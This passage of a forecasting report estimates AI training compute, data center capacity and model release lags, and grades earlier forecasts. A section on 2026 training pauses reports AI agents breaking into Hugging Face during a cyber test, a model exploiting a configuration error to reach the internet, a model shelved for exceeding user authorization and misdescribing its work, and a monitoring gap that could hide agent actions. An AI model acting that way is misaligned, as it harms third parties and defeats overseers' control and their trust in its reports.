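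| 40-fold (Grok 4 to Nesov's 2028 run) | 5.3-fold | 17 months |
| 100-fold | 8-fold | 21 months |

If a model can complete half of all four-hour tasks, 100 times more compute alone would raise that to tasks of about 32 hours, an eightfold increase in length. This estimate comes from two families of older models, and the gains seemed to shrink toward the top of the range, so the true increase may be smaller.

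#### The cost of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues mainly examine what happens if compute grows more slowly. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, because algorithmic progress slows along with compute.

They then used OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, models that complete half of month-long tasks arrive in 2033, four years later than if compute had stayed on its old trend. For models that complete 80% of these tasks, the delay is seven years. Longer and harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period.

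Allowing for shrinking returns to compute lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. Counting human researchers as well as experiments made little difference. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over enough of the research to speed up progress without more chips. If that happens, all these delays are too long. The dates would also move earlier if the time horizon has grown faster since 2025.

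#### Evidence from the models of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, apparently larger than Anthropic's Opus, is the best public sign that larger pretraining still produces worthwhile gains. *Over eight months of progress in two*, discussed earlier, describes a jump of that size. But without a reliable compute estimate, outsiders can't tell how much of the jump came from a larger model and how much from better methods or more RL. GPT-4.5's disappointing results are evidence against continued gains from larger pretraining.

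Nesov expects his 2028 model to be better than Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 is better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1. He starts with 15 times the raw compute of Mythos 5, doubles it for higher sparsity, then lowers the result to about 20 times the effective compute because of the data shortage. He estimates a price of about $33 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Mythos 5, because the model would have six times as many active parameters, partly offset by cheaper computing on Rubin.

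#### Separating compute from better algorithms

Algorithms will keep improving while companies build the data centers. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. At 3.5-fold a year, two years of progress would have the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, almost as much as the 15-fold increase from Mythos 5 to the 2028 run. That progress already includes the gain from higher sparsity, so adding the gain separately would count it twice.

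A released model will reflect both raw training compute and efficiency gains, and its performance alone won't show how much of the improvement came from new data centers. Forecasts that combine the two can also sound more dramatic than they are. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 100-fold in about 19 months, while raw compute takes almost three years to grow that much.

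## Dating the release

A company that has the chips, data and memory for a large training run still needs months to release a model to customers. It has to install and test the hardware, pretrain and post-train the model, and check it for dangerous behavior. In the two best-documented cases, the models came out five and a half months and seven months after the cluster was working.

### How long each stage takes

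Developers start using chips long before a site is full. At Stargate Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June 2025, and OpenAI was running early training and inference on them about a month later. The first building, with roughly 50,000 GPUs (about 130,000 H100e), took three months to fill, and Epoch AI counts it as operating from September 26.

xAI was faster at Colossus 1. Epoch AI's table has 25,000 H100e there on August 11, 2024, and 100,000 on September 2, which means 75,000 more chips in three weeks.

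Installation at Abilene also went faster than planned. In 2025 Data Center Dynamics relayed a Bloomberg report that the site would get 16,000 GB200s by the end of that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026. If each GB200 was a "superchip" with two GPUs, the 2026 target was 128,000 GPUs. The site passed that number in May 2026, seven months early, when its third and fourth buildings opened.

Pretraining took 90 to 100 days for GPT-4 and probably 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. Grok 3's pretraining time has to be calculated. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would take 133 days to perform the estimated 4.6e26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 67 days with 8-bit numbers. xAI released the model 168 days after the cluster reached 100,000 chips, which left between five weeks and a little over three months for everything else. At 30% utilization, 16-bit training would have taken 177 days, longer than the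 168 days available. So xAI must have had higher utilization, used 8-bit numbers for at least part of the run, or added chips during it.

The time from the end of pretraining to release varies the most. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for three months in mid-2022, according to Dean, and released it in March 2023, six to eight months after training ended. GPT-4.5 probably finished training in September 2024 and came out in February 2025, five months later.

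GPT-5.5 took much less time. On March 11, 2026, Altman said OpenAI was training a model at Abilene, very likely GPT-5.5, and customers had it by the end of April. So OpenAI needed at most seven weeks to finish training, testing and releasing it. Altman may have been talking about post-training, in which case the seven weeks cover only part of that stage.

Safety testing overlaps with post-training, so it has no clear length of its own. OpenAI concluded on August 7 that GPT-6 Astra might have a critical level of cyber capability, and began releasing it on September 3. Four weeks is therefore a reasonable minimum between a worrying test result and a release.

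Staged release added very little delay in that case. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organizations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days".

| Stage | Starting assumption | Past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Installing and testing chips | 1 to 3 months | 3 weeks for 75,000 chips at Colossus 1; 1 month to first use and 3 months to a full building at Abilene |
| Pretraining | 3 to 6 months | About 3 for GPT-4; 3 to 5.5 for GPT-4.5; roughly 2 to 4.5 for Grok 3 |
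| Post-training and testing | 2 to 4 months | Under 2 for GPT-5.5, perhaps only in part; 5 for GPT-4.5; 6 to 8 for GPT-4 |
| Staged release | None | Days for GPT-6 Astra |

The total lag of a real model is a better guide than a sum of separate stages, because it accounts for any overlap between them. Adding up the shortest times for each stage, and then the longest, would give a range of about four to 17 months, which is too wide to be useful. No single model had the longest time at every stage.

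### The lag in past cases

OpenAI says on its website that it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene on GB200 systems. It almost certainly trained Astra there too. Axios reported that OpenAI trained Astra at a Stargate site in Texas, and the two other Texas Stargate sites in Epoch AI's table, Shackelford and Milam, had no chips running in time.

| Model and site | Capacity at the start of the count | Release | Lag |
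|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100e, September 2, 2024 | February 17, 2025 | 5.5 months |
| GPT-5.5, Abilene | 130,000 H100e (one building), September 26, 2025 | April 2026 | 7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, Abilene | 250,000 H100e (two buildings), December 24, 2025 | September 3, 2026 | 8 months |

Each lag depends on the starting date. GPT-5.5 was released nine months after OpenAI first used the racks in July 2025, but only four months after the second building opened.

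Those four months would have been just enough for a run of the size Nesov suggests. Two buildings would perform 1.3e27 FLOP in 76 days at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers. A run that started when the second building opened would have finished around March 10, the day before Altman's remark. The schedule was therefore possible, but the run could also have been smaller and started earlier in one building.

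Astra's start date is inferred from the number of GPUs. OpenAI said it used more than 100,000, and two of Abilene's eight buildings hold about 100,000. The next two buildings opened only in late May 2026, 76 days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capability. That is too short for a 90-day pretraining run, so OpenAI probably began the run in the first two buildings. Those were probably still in use for GPT-5.5 in March. If Astra had to wait for them, training and testing took closer to six months, and the rest of the eight months was spent waiting for GPUs.

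New Carlisle, the Fairwater sites and Google's campuses don't yet provide a usable case. Epoch AI's table lists each site's users but not which models were trained there. New Carlisle had 300,000 H100e running in June 2025, and Fairwater Atlanta had 370,000 in October. With a seven-month lag, their first models would have appeared around January and May 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI released several models in that period and also trained at other sites. Google adds chips at more than a dozen campuses at once, so there is no single opening date to count from.

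Including construction makes the wait much longer. Crews began clearing land for Abilene's first two buildings on May 31, 2024, according to Epoch AI, almost 23 months before GPT-5.5 came out.

Martin Alderson's 12-month estimate is too long if counted from when the chips are working, but his minimum times for installation and training add up to seven months, the same as for GPT-5.5.

#### Training on part of a site

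All three models started training on a small part of their site's final capacity. GPT-5.5 started on at most two of Abilene's eight buildings, a quarter of the final capacity, and Astra probably started on the same two. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 chips and had doubled in size by the time Grok 3 was released.

The first model trained at a new site is therefore a poor guide to what the whole site can do. Someone who read in 2025 that Abilene would have a million H100e, and took GPT-5.5 as the result, would have underestimated the finished site about fourfold. A release forecast for a very large run has to count from the date when enough of the site is running for that run.

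### Working out a date

Suppose a site's buildings have power in January 2028. The starting assumptions are 1 to 3 months for installation, 3 to 6 for pretraining, and 2 to 4 for post-training and testing. The total is 6 to 13 months, so the model would be released between July 2028 and February 2029.

The measured lags narrow this range. They are counted from when the chips are working, so installation time must be added. With 1 to 3 months of installation and a lag of 5.5 to 8 months, the release falls between July and December 2028. If "usable in January 2028" means that the chips are already running by then, no installation time is added and the range becomes June to September 2028.

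The table applies the measured lags to three sites, assuming the listed capacity is running at the start of the month. The last column uses the later opening dates from the rule for discounting construction schedules.

| Site and capacity | Expected date | Release of a model using it | Release if the site is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, 1.0 million H100e | November 2026 | April to July 2027 | Already open |
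| Hyperion, 3.7 to 4.1 million H100e | January 2028 | June to September 2028 | February to May 2029 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, 4.5 million H100e | May 2028 | October 2028 to January 2029 | June to September 2029 |

The Hyperion row is the least realistic, because Epoch AI's table has the site going from nothing to millions of H100e in a single step. If Meta uses mostly Rubin chips, it would have to install over 400,000 GPUs, about as many as Abilene has. Filling Abilene took 17 months, but most of that time went into finishing the buildings, so Meta could be much faster if its buildings are ready. At the pace of Colossus 1, installing 400,000 chips would take about four months. Meta could start a smaller run on the first buildings, but a run that needs the whole site would probably not start in January.

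A larger run may also take longer than those in the table of past cases, which probably lasted about three months or somewhat more. The best length for a frontier run may be closer to nine months. If Meta pretrained for six months instead of three, the release window would move from June–September 2028 to September–December 2028.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026, both times after its models got past the limits of their test environments. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two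 weeks on the latest models intended for release.

OpenAI says that pause affected some of Astra's training, so the eight-month lag probably includes about two weeks of it. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold longer, until August 28. If that hold began on July 20, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, it lasted more than five weeks. The run is for future versions of Astra, so the delay will affect a later release.

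The second interruption came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, an incident OpenAI dated to September 20. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training of the most advanced models resumed on October 1, without internet access. The pause therefore lasted at most 11 days, but OpenAI didn't disclose its end until October 23, so dating it by the announcements would have given a length of about a month.

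#### A model that never came out

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026, but OpenAI held it back in late September. The company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within what users had authorized, or with how it described its work to them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

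Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer, depending on when in October the earlier model would have appeared. The delay was short because a company that rejects a model after post-training can usually keep the pretrained base and repeat the later stages. Rejecting the base would add three months or more of pretraining.

The shelving also shows why a release date is a weaker sign of progress than a training date. GPT-6.1 existed in September, but the public never saw it. Dean expects such gaps to widen for another reason. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company delays its releases in 2027 because its best models are already speeding up its own research. A forecast of when a model will exist could then be right even though the model hasn't been released.

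#### Status in December

OpenAI's two training pauses were both over by December 2026. Some of the measures that came with them will continue to slow training:

- OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% of the inference compute it monitors. RL consists mostly of inference, so if the monitoring runs on the same chips, an RL stage of three months would take about 3.6.
- OpenAI now trains and tests at a smaller scale before it starts its largest RL runs. This adds a step that earlier models didn't have.
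- The most advanced models train without internet access, so tasks that involve live websites probably need offline copies.

More interruptions are possible. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

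Anthropic also paused some work. At the end of August it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier RL environments for several weeks. It has since released Fable 5.2, but the release doesn't show whether it has resumed everything it paused.

Pauses like these affect post-training most, because that is when models run code and use tools. A company can keep pretraining its next model during a two-week pause in RL, so not every chip sits idle. OpenAI nevertheless describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Two weeks to two months is a reasonable allowance for delays to a model trained under similar conditions. Allowing two months would move the latest release date for a site with chips running in January 2028 from September to November.

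### Forecasts by year

Nesov's 2026 projection already includes a release lag. He assumes that a company trains each year's model on the hardware it has around the end of the previous year, so it would train its 2026 model on the 300 MW available for pretraining in late 2025. This assumption fits the measured lags, which imply that a run started at the beginning of a year would lead to a release between June and September.

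The AI 2027 forecast gives the months in which each model trains, and the table uses the month training ends. Epoch AI made its estimate for 2030 in 2024.

| Year | Nesov (FLOP) | AI 2027 (FLOP) | Epoch AI (FLOP) | Sites behind Nesov's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3e27 | 4e27 by February | | Running |
| 2027 | 6e27 | 2e28 by March, 4e28 by December | | Running |
| 2028 | 2e28 | | | Running or under construction |
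| 2029 | 8e28 | | | Partly under construction |
| 2030 | 1e29 | | 2e29 | Mostly not started |
| 2031 | 2.2e29 | | | Not started |

The Nesov and AI 2027 columns use different number formats. Dean counts 16-bit operations, while Nesov uses 8-bit numbers. By Dean's conversion, the 2e28 for March 2027 would be 4e28 with 8-bit numbers. On that basis, the AI 2027 model of early 2027 has almost seven times the compute of Nesov's model for the same year and twice that of his model for 2028. Part of the gap exists because Dean includes post-training, which Nesov leaves out.

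Nesov expects pretraining compute to grow about fourfold from 2028 to 2029, as pretraining moves from Blackwell to Rubin chips and from 3 GW to 5 GW. He expects it to grow by only a quarter from 2029 to 2030, when the run gets 7 GW but still uses Rubin. Companies will need the newest chips, a generation called Feynman, to serve their largest models. In his forecast, the first Feynman chips become available for pretraining in 2031, and 11 GW of them perform 2.2e29 FLOP in three months.

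Over the five years, his projection grows about 2.8-fold a year, well below the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured for past frontier models. Reaching Epoch AI's figure of 2e29 for 2030 from 1.3e27 in 2026 would take growth of 3.5-fold a year, which is between those two rates.

#### Which years rest on construction

Several companies already have the 1 GW that Nesov's forecast requires for 2027, and Abilene alone comes close. The 3 GW for 2028 would have to come from sites running now and others due to open over the next year or so. If one or two of the largest opened late, the training run would be smaller or slip into 2029.

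From 2029 on, the projection depends on sites that nobody can count yet. Nesov takes the growth after 2027 from a SemiAnalysis estimate of the world's AI compute. On that basis, a leading company would go from 10 GW in late 2027 to 17 GW a year later, 28 GW in 2029 and 40 GW in 2030. The nine largest known sites, used by several companies, should have a total of 12.7 GW at the end of 2028. A single company with 17 GW would need many other sites, some probably under construction and some not.

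A site that opens in late 2029 may not need to start construction until 2028, so its absence from earlier satellite images isn't evidence that it won't be built. But a forecast for 2030 or 2031 depends on predicting investment decisions, and satellite images can't confirm it.

### How earlier forecasts did

The earlier forecasts have had time to go wrong, and most of them promised too much too soon.

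| Forecast | Expected | Outcome or current estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, December 2024 | 2e26 to 6e26 FLOP in 2025 | Grok 3, about 4.6e26, February 2025 | None |
| Dean, April 2025 | 1e27 by May 2025 | Grok 4, about 5e26, July 2025 | 2 times too high |
| Nesov, December 2024 | 5e27 in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 7e26 to 1.4e27, September 2026 | 4 to 7 times too high |
| Dean, April 2025 | 4e27 by February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, as above | 3 to 6 times too high |
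| Nesov, December 2024 | Systems for 5e28, built in 2026–2027 | Nesov now expects 2e28 in 2028 and 8e28 in 2029 | 1 to 2 years too early |

The outcomes are also estimates, and Astra's is rough. Nesov's guess for Mythos 5 is in the same range, so using that model instead would hardly change the result. Both older forecasts counted 16-bit operations, so the higher error in the two Astra rows is the fairer one.

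Nesov's forecast for 2025 was right about the largest training runs but overestimated how common the resulting models would be. He expected them to be everywhere that year, but if his later guess about GPT-5.1 is correct, the most widely used ChatGPT models probably still used a base model from early 2024.

#### The run of 5e27 in 2026

His forecast for 2026 assumed a training system of 500,000 B200 chips, equivalent to about 1.25 million H100s, running for four months. His newer figure for the same year assumes the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months. With about a sixth of the hardware and a run a quarter shorter, the total should have fallen about eightfold. The published figure fell only about fourfold, from 5e27 to 1.3e27, because he now counts 8-bit operations, which doubles the total.

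OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than the whole system Nesov described, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain the miss. But the largest site in the world had only 470,000, and the three Microsoft sites then running that Epoch AI links to OpenAI had 730,000 in total. To assemble that system, OpenAI would have had to connect several sites and take most of its chips away from customers and experiments, which it didn't do. No single site had a million H100e until Colossus 2 reached that number in mid-2026.

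Google was in a similar position. Nesov had expected it to have, by the end of 2025, two groups of nearby sites with about 1 GW each, one of them in Ohio. The three Google sites in Ohio that Epoch AI tracks had about 440,000 H100 equivalents in total, about a third of the compute of a system of 500,000 B200s.

#### The runs in AI 2027

Dean was nearly right about OpenAI's total compute in 2025, so his errors also come from how much of it he assumed went into one model. He based his 4e27 on about 650,000 H100e in use for eight months, while the estimate for Astra is based on 250,000 H100e for about 100 days. Dean's figure therefore uses 2.6 times as many chips for 2.4 times as long, a combined factor of about six. OpenAI may have trained Astra for longer than 100 days, which would make his error smaller.

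He also assumes that each training run starts only a month or two after the previous one ends. In practice, OpenAI released many models from the same base model and trained new base models less often.

#### The 5e28 systems

In December 2024, Nesov expected companies to build $150 billion training systems of about 5 GW each during 2026 and 2027. He thought they would be ready for training by 2028, or perhaps late 2027. Companies have committed that kind of money. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it had already secured more than the 10 GW of American capacity it had promised for 2029, but its flagship site, Abilene, had only about 200 MW running that month.

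No 5 GW training site now under construction is due to be finished by 2028. The largest site planned for that year, Fairwater Wisconsin, should have less than half that power. Nesov now estimates that pretraining will use 3 GW for the 2028 model and 5 GW for the model a year later. His published figure of 5e28 operations falls between the estimates for those two models, so its expected date has slipped by about a year. If he meant 16-bit operations, as in his other estimates at the time, the same run would count as 1e29 in his newer estimates, and he now expects a run of that size in 2030.

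His current numbers already allow for much of this, so cutting them by another factor of four to seven would be too harsh. His figure for 2027 can be tested first. The complete Abilene site could perform about 6e27 FLOP in 90 days, which matches his projection for that year, and a model trained on the whole site from November 2026 should come out between April and July 2027. If OpenAI's largest model by the end of that summer has used much less compute, the reason will probably again be the share of its chips that the company gave to one run, because the site is already open.
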